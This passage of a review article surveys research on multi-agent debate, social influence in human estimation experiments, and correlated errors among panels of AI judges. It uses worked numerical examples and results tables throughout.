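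Agents that share a model and the same documents have little new evidence to offer each other. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had panels of three identical judges decide whether given evidence supported a claim. The panels were reliably better than a single judge on two benchmarks and reliably worse on one, with no clear difference on three. The arguments in the second round added little that was new. The single judge was a different variant of the model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of debate.

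### Debating only when an agent is unsure

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that both theories can be right. They say debate is neutral when agents and the flow of information are symmetric, and helps when an agent has a good answer that others can recognise. Their method drops the symmetry by having a leader answer first. If the probabilities behind its answer indicate doubt, the leader consults other agents one at a time and revises its answer. Otherwise, the process stops.

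With Gemini-2.0-Flash on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, this method scored 87.2 per cent. A vote of seven scored 86.4 and ordinary debate among three agents scored 74.8. The method used about a fifth as much text as the vote and a tenth as much as ordinary debate. Its lead over the vote is four problems, so the reduction in text matters more than the gain in accuracy.

Once the symmetry is broken, debate is no longer guaranteed to be neutral, but it won't necessarily improve accuracy. Yoa and colleagues' proof of a gain assumes that the leader becomes more accurate when another agent gives a good response, and does no worse when none does.

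### Confidence and diverse starts

The tally model also gives every answer the same weight. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have agents state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and their theory weights each answer by that confidence. If 60 per cent of answers are right, and average confidence is 8 for right answers and 5 for wrong ones, the right answers get (0.6 × 8)/(0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5), or about 71 per cent, of the weight. Expected accuracy then rises from round to round, but it would fall if wrong answers came with more confidence than right ones. Because language models are often overconfident, the researchers trained their models to report confidence accurately and to take other agents' confidence into account.

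They also changed how they chose the starting answers. Instead of drawing five at random, they drew ten and picked the five that differed most. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the proportion of debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79 to 91 per cent. *When Debate Helps* (2026) distinguishes failures in which no agent proposed the right answer from failures to choose it. More varied starting answers are meant to reduce the first kind.

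But picking diverse answers can also make the right one rarer. If seven of ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the most diverse five include only two right answers, so the right answer's share drops from 70 to 40 per cent. This would do harm if agents merely counted answers. Zhu and colleagues' proof that diversity helps assumes that debates with more distinct starting answers are at least as likely to succeed as those with fewer, which holds only if agents can tell good answers from bad ones.

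With both changes, Qwen2.5-7B beat the vote on all eight test sets, by 0.5 to 7.1 points. Some of this gain may come from the additional training rather than from confidence. Its advantage over agents that started from diverse answers and had similar training without the confidence reward was 0.1 to 5.2 points. Used alone, diverse starting answers need no training, and the results ranged from 2.1 points below the vote to 3.9 points above it.

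### Training agents to criticise

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, keep the tallies but add a second source of change, the agent's own critique of the arguments. After each round, an agent adds the answers it has seen and also m further counts, which it divides between the possible answers according to its critique. If the critique gives the right answer an average of r counts, the agent's expected accuracy becomes

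p + (r − mp)/(S + n + m)

The critique helps only if the share of its counts that goes to the right answer is larger than p, the share that answer already has. Take an agent with p = 0.6 and a total tally of 10, who sees five answers and adds five counts of its own. If four of those five counts go to the right answer on average, its expected accuracy rises by (4 − 3)/20, to 0.65. If only two do, it falls to 0.55. Gains shrink in later rounds because the tallies grow.

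To improve the critique, the researchers gave a model pairs of its own solutions to mathematics problems, often with conflicting answers, and rewarded it for reaching the right answer. They then tested debates of five agents on four mathematics benchmarks. One round of debate beat a vote on the first answers by an average of 1.7 to 4.9 points, depending on the model and how the pairs were chosen. For models trained only to solve problems alone, the difference ranged from −0.6 to 0.8 points. Each comparison used the same trained model for the vote and the debate, so better individual problem-solving alone does not explain the gain.

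The benefit was uneven. One of the trained models still scored 1 to 2 points below the vote on MATH-500. On the other three benchmarks, more rounds of debate first raised accuracy and then lowered it. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to shrinking gains from critique and to answers becoming more alike, so fewer independent errors cancel out in the final vote.

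## What experiments with people found

Several experiments have tested how people respond to one another's estimates. In the usual design, people estimate a number alone, see some information about others' answers, and then revise their estimates. The results are consistent about how this affects the spread of opinions, but much less so about how it affects accuracy.

### Twelve groups in Zurich

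The best-known experiment is reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). The researchers divided 144 students into twelve groups of twelve and asked each group six questions about Swiss geography and crime. Students sat in separate cubicles and answered every question five times. They earned money for each answer within 40 per cent of the truth, and more for closer ones.

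On two of the questions, students learned nothing about the others' answers between rounds. On another two they saw the arithmetic mean of the group's latest answers, and on the last two they saw all twelve answers and how each had changed. The questions rotated between groups, so each question came up under all three conditions.

| Question | True value | Geometric mean of first answers | Arithmetic mean of first answers |
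|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants per square kilometre, Switzerland | 184 | 132 | 2,644 |
| Border between Switzerland and Italy (km) | 734 | 338 | 1,959 |
| New inhabitants of Zurich, 2006 | 10,067 | 8,178 | 26,773 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 174 | 838 |
| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 285 | 1,017 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 6,039 | 135,051 |

A few very large guesses pulled the arithmetic mean above the true value on every question, while the geometric mean was always somewhat too low. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured diversity and collective error on a logarithmic scale.

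When students saw other people's answers, the diversity of their own answers fell sharply, but collective error did not fall significantly. The answers also shifted so that the truth lay nearer the edge of the group's range. The wisdom-of-crowds indicator, which runs from 0 to 6 in a group of twelve, was about one point lower than among students who did not see others' answers. Even so, students who had seen others' answers gained more confidence in their own.

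These results are weaker evidence of harm than the paper's title suggests. Collective error fell slightly under social influence, especially when students saw the arithmetic mean. Lorenz and colleagues attributed this to the geometric mean, which started below the truth in this experiment and drifted upward. They showed students the arithmetic mean because few would have understood the geometric one. The arithmetic mean was also easy to manipulate, and some students entered absurdly large numbers to see how far they could raise it. The researchers removed those answers from the analysis.

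Mavrodiev and colleagues later described the groups as moving away from the truth, and showed that their model of influence and conviction can produce such a movement. The match is loose, however. In their simulations the arithmetic mean was only about 43 per cent above the geometric mean, whereas in the table it is between three and twenty-two times as high. With the first answers in the table, the model would predict that weak influence helps on every question. If everyone came to agree on the arithmetic mean, the group would end up worse off than at the start on five of the six. (The table pools all 144 students, so the starting points of individual groups would have varied.)

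### Better individuals in a group that is no better

In *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, Farrell (2011) pointed out that individual students in the same experiment became more accurate when they saw one another's answers.

Both findings can be true. By the diversity identity, if diversity falls and collective error stays the same, the average individual squared error must also fall. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, made this argument for the Zurich team and said that the students should therefore be expected to earn more. But the identity doesn't guarantee higher payments. Payments depended on coming within 40 per cent of the truth, so a group that all agreed on a figure 50 per cent too high would have earned nothing.

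The two sides disagreed about confidence. Farrell suggested that students became more confident because their answers had improved. Rauhut replied that the students rated their confidence before they learned what they had earned. Their added confidence could still have been reasonable, because anyone who knows that averages tend to be accurate has some reason to trust an answer that has moved towards one. The danger Rauhut describes is to an outsider, who may mistake twelve similar, confident answers for independent ones.

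Other experiments have found that individuals became more accurate. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014), people estimated quantities such as the percentage of American deaths due to heart attacks, and their estimates improved after they interacted. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds. The median individual error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange and only to 9.8 after the second.

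### Revisions and distance from the mean

Proportionate updating is a stricter prediction than convergence, because it says that someone twice as far from the group average should move twice as far towards it. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2013), in *Quantifying the effects of social influence*, tested this on the answers of the Zurich students who had seen the mean. They found that revisions grew linearly with distance from the mean, as the social influence term in their model assumes.

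A straight line alone does not prove that people influenced one another. If students forgot their first answers and guessed again, those who had started far above the mean would usually land much lower, so their revisions would also grow in proportion to the gap. But the new guesses would be as widely scattered as the old ones. In Zurich the answers drew together when students saw what others had said and hardly at all when they did not, so at least part of the movement was a response to other people. Measuring how large a part would require comparing the slope of the line with the slope among students who did not see others' answers.

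The skewed answers are another difficulty, because the few students with enormous guesses were much further from the mean than everyone else. Such points can largely determine a fitted line, so the line may describe how outliers move toward the mean more accurately than it describes how typical members respond.

Results were less uniform in experiments where people saw something other than a group mean. In *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, 89 sociology students took part in 617 exchanges of opinion, and on average they again moved roughly in proportion to their distance from the source. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* found that another person's estimate had the most influence at intermediate distances. A nearby estimate served mainly as confirmation, and a very distant one had less influence. But in the experiment by Jayles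 and colleagues, people gave more weight to social information the further it was from their own estimate.

A constant α is thus a reasonable first approximation of how people revise their judgements when they see a group average, but it is not a general law. It also describes only the average person, and individuals differ in ways that affect accuracy.

### Forty people, with and without a hub

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a larger experiment with 1,360 people recruited online. Participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They gave one answer alone and then revised it twice.

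The researchers ran thirteen trials, each with two networks of 40 people. In the decentralised network, everyone saw the average answer of four others. The centralised network was a star, in which 39 people saw only the answer of one randomly chosen person at the hub, who saw the average of their answers. Another 320 people, in eight control groups, revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

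| Change from first to third answer | Decentralised network | Control groups |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the answers | −43% | −3% |
| Average individual error | −23% | −3% |
| Error of the group's mean | −10% | No significant change |

The Zurich team had found no significant gain for the group, but in this study the mean of the decentralised networks improved in twelve of the thirteen trials. The median also improved, by 12 per cent, though this has a simpler explanation on questions where participants counted things. On those questions, the mean of the first answers usually lay on the same side of the median as the truth, so a median that moved towards the mean also moved towards the truth.

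The improvement of the mean needs another explanation, since the mean would not be expected to move if everyone responded equally. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018), a dissertation that includes this experiment, attributes the improvement to larger revisions by people with larger initial errors. The correlation between initial error and size of revision was 0.41. Part of this correlation is expected, because people with large errors also tended to be further from their neighbours' average. Among people at the same distance from that average, the correlation was still 0.25.

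Suppose the truth is 100 and two people answer 110 and 150, so their mean is 130. If each moves 40 per cent of the way to the mean, they reach 118 and 142 and the mean stays at 130. If instead the more accurate person moves 20 per cent of the way and the other 60 per cent, they reach 114 and 138, and the mean falls to 126. If they repeat this until they agree, they settle on 120, because the more accurate person moves less each time and so that person's original answer gets three quarters of the weight.

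The data fit this mechanism. Across 59 group estimates in the decentralised networks, the mean improved more when the link between error and revision was stronger (correlation 0.71). A person's error on one question barely predicted their error on another (average correlations of 0.04 and 0.03 for the two types of question), so the accurate people were not a fixed set of experts. Instead, people seem to have had some sense of which of their answers were good.

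Deferring too much to the more accurate person can also do harm. If the truth is 100 and the answers are 80 and 125, the mean is 102.5, which is closer to the truth than either answer. If the first person again has three quarters of the influence, the two agree on about 91, which is further from the truth than the mean.

Participants differed widely in how they revised. In about 84 per cent of first revisions, the new answer lay in the range from the person's own first answer to the neighbours' average. These people moved 37 per cent of the way on average, but 19 per cent of them did not move at all. In the other first revisions, people moved away from their neighbours' average or went past it. In the second revision, people whose answers stayed within the range moved only 26 per cent of the remaining distance. Conviction in their own first answers would produce such a slowdown, and if the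 neighbours' average had stayed the same, conviction about half as strong as social influence would have been enough. But people may also have tired of revising.

### What the hub did

In the star networks, diversity fell by 42 per cent, almost exactly as much as in the decentralised ones, but the mean did not reliably become more or less accurate. The change in its accuracy depended on the hub's first answer. On 30 of the 57 questions where the hub responded, that answer was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, and the average error of the mean fell from 0.56 to 0.32 standard deviations. On the other 27, it was on the opposite side, and the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01.

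Becker reports a correlation of 0.92 between the change in the group's mean and the gap between the hub's first answer and that mean. This agrees with the theory of unequal influence, in which a hub's private error does not cancel out. The link between accuracy and stubbornness, which had improved the decentralised groups, had no significant effect here. The hubs became more accurate because they saw the average of 39 answers, but their first answers had already affected everybody else.

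A hub can improve the group's estimate even when the hub is less accurate than the group. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a hub who guesses 120 is further from the truth but still pulls the mean in the right direction. A randomly chosen hub can therefore help or hurt the group, and in this experiment the two were about equally likely.

Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of the size found in the decentralised networks. The slight fall in collective error in Zurich is consistent with that. The experiments also used different measures. The Zurich team judged the geometric mean, which was drifting upwards, while Becker and colleagues judged mainly the arithmetic mean, which moved because some people shifted further towards others' estimates than others did.

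### The shape of the first estimates

Almaatouq and colleagues give a different reason why contact helps some groups and not others. They use a model to compare the plain mean of the first estimates with an average that gives one random member extra weight. If the estimates have a long tail of very high values, a few members with huge errors can pull the plain mean far too high. A randomly chosen member is unlikely to be one of them, so giving that member extra weight usually moves the average closer to most of the group's estimates.

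The five first opinions in the earlier example were 10, 20, 40, 80 and 350, with a mean of 100. If the opinion of one member chosen at random gets a third of the total weight and the plain mean gets the rest, the result is 70, 73, 80, 93 or 183, depending on who is chosen. If the truth is 40, the first four results are closer to it than the plain mean is, but if the truth is 150, only 183 is closer.

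Almaatouq and colleagues score influence by how often it brings the group closer to the truth. This choice of measure matters because extra weight on a random member can make a group more accurate on most occasions but less accurate on average. When the truth is 40, the plain mean has a squared error of 3,600, but the five possible results have an average squared error of 5,400, because the rare choice of the member at 350 produces such a large error. In this model, extra weight on a random member always raises the expected squared error.

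Their reanalysis of four experiments, covering 687 group estimates, also compared groups with more and less centralised influence. The more centralised groups had smaller errors on tasks where a lognormal curve fitted the first estimates better than a normal one, and larger errors on tasks where the normal curve fitted better.

The analysis treats any contact as more centralised than none, on the grounds that some people always talk more or yield less, so it is not a clean test of hubs. The results may also partly reflect the mechanism that Becker and colleagues found. When estimates have a long upper tail, the members with enormous guesses are often the least accurate. If they revise the most, the mean falls even without a hub.

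The shape of the distribution of first estimates can be calculated before anyone knows the truth, so in principle it could be used to decide whether to let a group talk. But anyone with those estimates can also take their median (40 in the example), which protects against wild guesses without any contact between group members.

### Less diversity, with or without accuracy

Loss of diversity is the most consistent finding. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) combined six experiments, including the one in Zurich and the one with networks of 40, into 2,236 cases of one group answering one question. The variance of the answers fell in 90 per cent of cases and rose in 9 per cent.

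Individuals usually became more accurate as well. In decentralised networks and in free discussion, people who revised their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in groups whose mean became less accurate. In star networks whose mean got worse, people who revised did no better than chance. Pilgrim and Becker found no sign that the most accurate participants became less accurate by listening to others, but they sorted people only into quarters, so they could have missed a loss among a few true experts.

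The group's own accuracy showed no such regularity. Pilgrim and Becker derive a formula for how far the mean moves if members repeatedly average one another's opinions:

change in the mean / initial standard deviation = c × r

Here c is the standard deviation of the members' influence weights divided by the average weight, and r is the correlation between the weights and the members' errors, where an error is positive if the estimate is too high. For the two people who answered 110 and 150, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so c is 0.5. The person with the lower answer has more influence, so r is −1. The standard deviation of their initial answers is 20, and the mean falls by 10, from 130 to 120.

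If everyone has equal influence, c is zero and the mean does not change. If influence is unequal, accuracy depends on whether the stubborn and the widely heard members are on the same side of the mean as the truth. It also depends on the mean's initial error, because when that error is small, the mean can improve only a little and can easily overshoot the truth. Pilgrim and Becker could not check the formula against the experiments, because they could not determine each person's influence from the data.

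In most of these experiments, people could exchange only numbers, whereas discussion can also add reasons and facts. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* notes that in several studies, the average of answers that small groups agreed on was more accurate than the average from a large crowd of people answering independently, although it remains unclear which ways of discussing produce this gain.

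The experiments also had people commit to an answer before seeing anyone else's. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2020) argue that this step is essential. Social information tends to help when people can revise their votes after everyone has voted independently, but it tends to do harm when they see earlier votes before casting their own, much as in an information cascade.

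## How many independent votes a panel of AI judges contains

The judges on an AI panel usually answer separately, which rules out herding but not shared error.

### From one judge to a panel

To run a panel, a developer gives several models the same instructions and the same item, such as a question, a reference answer and the answer to grade. A program then combines their verdicts. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) used three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) in place of GPT-4, then the usual judge. The program took the majority vote when the verdicts were "correct" or "incorrect", and averaged scores from 1 to 5 because three judges often produced no clear majority on that scale.

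Using a single large model as the judge was expensive, and models tend to rate their own outputs too highly. GPT-4 ranked another version of itself second among a group of chatbots, while human voters ranked it fourth. A mixed panel reduces the effect of this bias, and this panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4.

The panel also agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On three sets of questions, the panel scored 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, and GPT-4 scored 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83. GPT-4 was a rather weak baseline, since telling it not to "overthink" raised its lowest score from 0.63 to 0.73.

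Comparing the panel with its best member is a harder test, and the panel usually won by a small margin. It beat all three members on two of the sets, by 0.014 and 0.004, and lost to Haiku by 0.006 on the other. Its ranking of chatbots was also closer to that of human voters than any single member's ranking was.

### Nine judges from seven developers

Guneet Kohli tested a larger panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The nine judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common human label counted as correct. Kohli used 1,000 pairs from the main dataset, MNLI, and 1,000 from a similar one, SNLI. On 1,000 items from a third dataset, AlphaNLI, the judges chose which of two explanations better fitted a pair of observations. On RewardBench, they picked the better of two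 answers to a prompt, which is closer to the normal work of AI judges.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Expected accuracy of an independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

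On the main set, the vote beat the best judge by two items in a thousand. The program broke ties arbitrarily on eleven items, so this lead is not meaningful. On the other three sets, the best judge beat the vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items of the main set, and that label was correct on 290 of them (90.9 per cent). On the remaining items, the majority label was correct 63.1 per cent of the time. Agreement is therefore useful evidence that a verdict is correct, but much weaker evidence than it would be if the judges were independent.

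Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The average error correlation was 0.39 for judges from different developers and 0.44 for judges from the same one. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the effective number of independent votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

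### What independent judges would have scored

To estimate the accuracy of an independent panel, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human labels disagreed. Within each group, and for each correct label, Kohli counted how often each judge gave each possible label. A simulation then drew each judge's vote independently from these frequencies and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times for each item.

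The simulated judges match the real ones in accuracy, in which labels they confuse, and in how much worse they do on items that people disagree about. Their errors are otherwise independent. On the main set, the simulated panel had an expected accuracy of 94 per cent, 22 points above the real panel's.

That figure is probably too high. Kohli calculated the simulated majority's accuracy for each way the votes could split, then weighted the results by how often the real panel's votes split that way. The real panel was unanimous on 32 per cent of items, but nine independent judges with the same average accuracy, 67.5 per cent, would be unanimous on only about 3 per cent. The calculation therefore gives too much weight to unanimous votes, which are the most accurate.

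A cruder calculation avoids this problem. If nine independent judges are each right 67.5 per cent of the time, their vote is right about 87 per cent of the time when all wrong votes go to one label, and about 94 per cent when they split evenly between two. Both figures would be lower if some items were harder than others, so the true shortfall may be well below 22 points.

Another of Kohli's tests shows more directly that difficulty is not the whole explanation. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar extent. If that kind of difficulty were the only reason the judges erred together, the correlation between their errors would have stayed about the same, but it fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

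Kohli also compared the judges with people, by drawing ten of the hundred human labels at random for each item. These simulated human panels had effective numbers of 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 on the three sentence datasets, which correspond to error correlations of 0.08 to 0.16, well below those of the models. However, the comparison favours people, because the correct label is by definition the one that most people chose, so a large enough human panel, unlike a panel of models, can hardly be wrong.

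### When the answer key is doubtful

Mistakes in the answer key can make independent judges look dependent. Suppose nine judges each get 90 per cent of yes-or-no items right, independently of one another, but the key is wrong on 10 per cent. On those items, most of the judges give the right answer and are marked wrong together. Measured against the key, their errors have a correlation of 0.39 and the effective number is 2.2, as on Kohli's main set.

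Doubtful labels contributed to Kohli's result. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the people chose the supposedly correct label. Across all 51, an average of 35 per cent of people chose the panel's answer.

Doubtful labels can explain only part of the correlation. The effective number of independent votes was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, and it was even lower on RewardBench, which does not take its correct answers from a poll of annotators.

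Some researchers instead check whether judges agree with one another more than with the truth. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judges agreed more with one another on all seven sets of graded scores. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports the same for models that predicted the results of A/B tests, experiments in which different users see different versions of a product. In that study, the truth comes from what users did, not from annotators' opinions. Still, this kind of evidence is weaker than it looks, because random noise in the labels, or in the results of close A/B tests, lowers the judges' agreement with the truth without affecting their agreement with one another.

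Comparisons with pooled human labels can also overstate how good AI judges are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that when the human raters disagree, these comparisons often make the judges appear to match or surpass people.

### Shared mistakes across hundreds of models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes in a much larger collection of models. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

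For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. This differs from error correlation, which measures whether two models fail on the same questions. Both matter for a vote, because even when many models fail on the same question, a wrong answer seldom wins if their errors are spread over several options.

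On the leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

Random picking is a low baseline for agreement, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 60 per cent of wrong answers go to one option and 20 per cent to each of two others, two independent models will choose the same option on 44 per cent of the questions they both get wrong. Tempting options might account for much of the agreement, but they would not by themselves explain why it varied from pair to pair. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models that had the same developer, shared an architecture or were similar in size. Accurate models also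 agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for these factors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a different measure. The measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it defines chance agreement as the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the real ones. Two independent models that are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions would agree about 65.3 per cent of the time. If the real models agree 80 per cent of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give each option, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

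Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they do not think difficulty explains the trend.

### Newer and larger panels

The models in those studies are now old, but newer models' errors are at least as correlated. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave Kohli's three sentence tasks to 32 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The effective numbers were 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00. By the formula, these imply average error correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, all higher than in Kohli's panel. This fits the finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes, although the larger panel also included up to five models from one developer.

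Li and colleagues also tried a standard that does not require a single correct label. If 60 per cent of people choose one label, 30 per cent another and 10 per cent the third, an ideal panel might divide its votes the same way. On the three tasks, the 32 judges reproduced the human shares as closely as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would. Li and colleagues extrapolated that even an unlimited number of similar judges would do no better than about four people.

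A different measure, based on how varied the judges' departures from the human shares were, gave figures between 4.2 and 6.5. The number of people a panel is worth therefore depends on what the panel is used for. Varied departures can still leave the panel's average far from the human one, so the earlier, lower figures are more relevant to anyone who uses the average.

Asking one judge repeatedly adds even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries from repeated draws of a single model and tested them on pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. For Qwen3 models, errors correlated across draws at 0.94 to 0.97. The smallest of these models was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote, 47.5 per cent with three and 48.2 per cent with five.

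Yang and colleagues then predicted each jury's accuracy with the beta-distribution model of correlated votes. These predictions were typically off by less than one percentage point, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their votes were independent.

### When models supervise other models

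Shared mistakes distort the grades that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each developer and used its answers as the key for grading other models. When such a judge gets a question wrong, it marks correct answers as wrong and answers that repeat its mistake as right. As a result, the judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones.

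Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from other models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67 per cent of a more accurate Llama model's. Stopping models from grading themselves is therefore not enough to prevent favouritism.

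Differences between models also help when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on data labelled by small models. The larger models gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from those of the small models.

As models become more accurate, they can fail together less often even if their mistakes become more similar. Two models with an accuracy of 70 per cent and an error correlation of 0.3 both fail on about 15 per cent of questions. If accuracy rises to 90 per cent and the correlation doubles to 0.6, both fail on about 6 per cent. But the second model becomes less useful as a check on the first, because it is right on 36 per cent of the questions the first gets wrong, down from 49 per cent. This is a problem when people can't easily check the outputs themselves and rely on a second model to find mistakes.

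### When nobody knows which judge is best

If a panel's vote is less accurate than its best judge, that is a serious criticism only if someone could have identified that judge beforehand. Otherwise, it is fairer to compare the vote with the average judge. On Kohli's main set, the vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the average judge 67.5 per cent.

The difference is larger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 74.6 per cent for the average model and 90.5 per cent for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The vote beat eleven of the fifteen models, so someone who had to pick one at random would have done better to poll them all.

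At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and the researchers conclude that the models collectively know the answers even though a vote can't extract them. This inference is weak because each question had only four options. If fifteen people guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7 per cent of the questions. A few of the hardest questions were also unfair, for instance because they referred to a document the models did not receive.

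If some items have known answers, one can use them to look for the best model. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tried every panel of three from pools of 20 to 30 models on three question-answering benchmarks. The panel's vote beat its best member in 10.0, 4.7 and 0.6 per cent of panels respectively. When Kim chose the best member on half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 16.2, 12.8 and 3.4 per cent of panels. A few hundred questions with known answers were therefore usually enough to find a single model that did at least as well as the vote.

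These pools contained models of very different accuracy, so many panels combined one strong model with two weaker ones that could outvote it. Panels of similarly accurate judges come closer to matching the best single judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible panels of three from its five best judges. Their accuracies ranged from 88.8 to 89.6 per cent, and the best panel beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

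The best judge on one task may not be the best on another. Qwen3-32B came first on Kohli's main set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on RewardBench. A different model led on each of the three sets of paired answers that Yang and colleagues used. A panel is therefore reasonable for a new kind of task that has no items with known answers for testing the judges.

A panel can also be a useful substitute for human graders even if it contains few independent votes. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), expert panels and a jury of models both scored diagnoses of hospital patients. The jury's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.40 for a second human panel. The second panel scored only 30 cases, while the jury scored 300, so the second panel's correlation is much less certain.

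### When wrong answers scatter

Panels do better when the models work out answers to open questions than when they choose between a few labels. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) asked four models from different developers to solve each problem once, without seeing one another's work, and took the most common answer. Liu compared this with the most common answer among twelve attempts by one model, Qwen3-235B. Both methods could choose only answers that Qwen had produced. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the panel chose correctly on 56.7 per cent and Qwen's own vote on 36.7 per cent. The panel chose the correct answer whenever Qwen had produced it. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

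A competition problem has hundreds of possible answers, so models that get it wrong usually give different wrong answers. In Liu's model, a panel agrees on a wrong answer only if all its members err and all make the same error. If each erring model has a one-in-two chance of giving the most common wrong answer, four erring models all give it only one time in sixteen. But a judge that must say "correct" or "incorrect" can be wrong in only one way, so judges that all err always agree.

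Liu measured how often the four models all gave the same wrong answer, an error that no vote among them can correct. This happened on none of the competition problems, 3 per cent of the science questions and 14 per cent of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge with up to ten options per question.

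## How AI estimates and forecasts err together

Errors can cancel more in numerical estimates than in verdicts, because one estimate can be too high and another too low. With small language models, though, very little of the error cancels. Forecasts of yes-or-no events are harder to assess, because part of every forecaster's error comes from the event itself.

### Two and a half million rough estimates

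Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers to their 529 Fermi questions from 15 models that had not yet seen one another's answers. Each model answered every question about 350 times. Anyone can download the models, which have between 3 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

The middle half of the true values ran from about 60 to about 40,000,000, so the researchers measured errors in orders of magnitude. An answer ten times too high has an error of +1, and one a hundred times too low has an error of −2. Depending on the model, 12 to 34 per cent of answers came within a factor of about three of the truth, and 30 to 63 per cent were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

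For the median model, 91 per cent of the variance in these errors came from the part that all its answers to a question had in common. Every model tended to overestimate quantities below a million and underestimate those above a billion, so the answers covered a narrower range than the true values. A linear trend of this kind explains only about 17 per cent of the common part, and the rest differs from question to question in ways that the size of the quantity does not predict.

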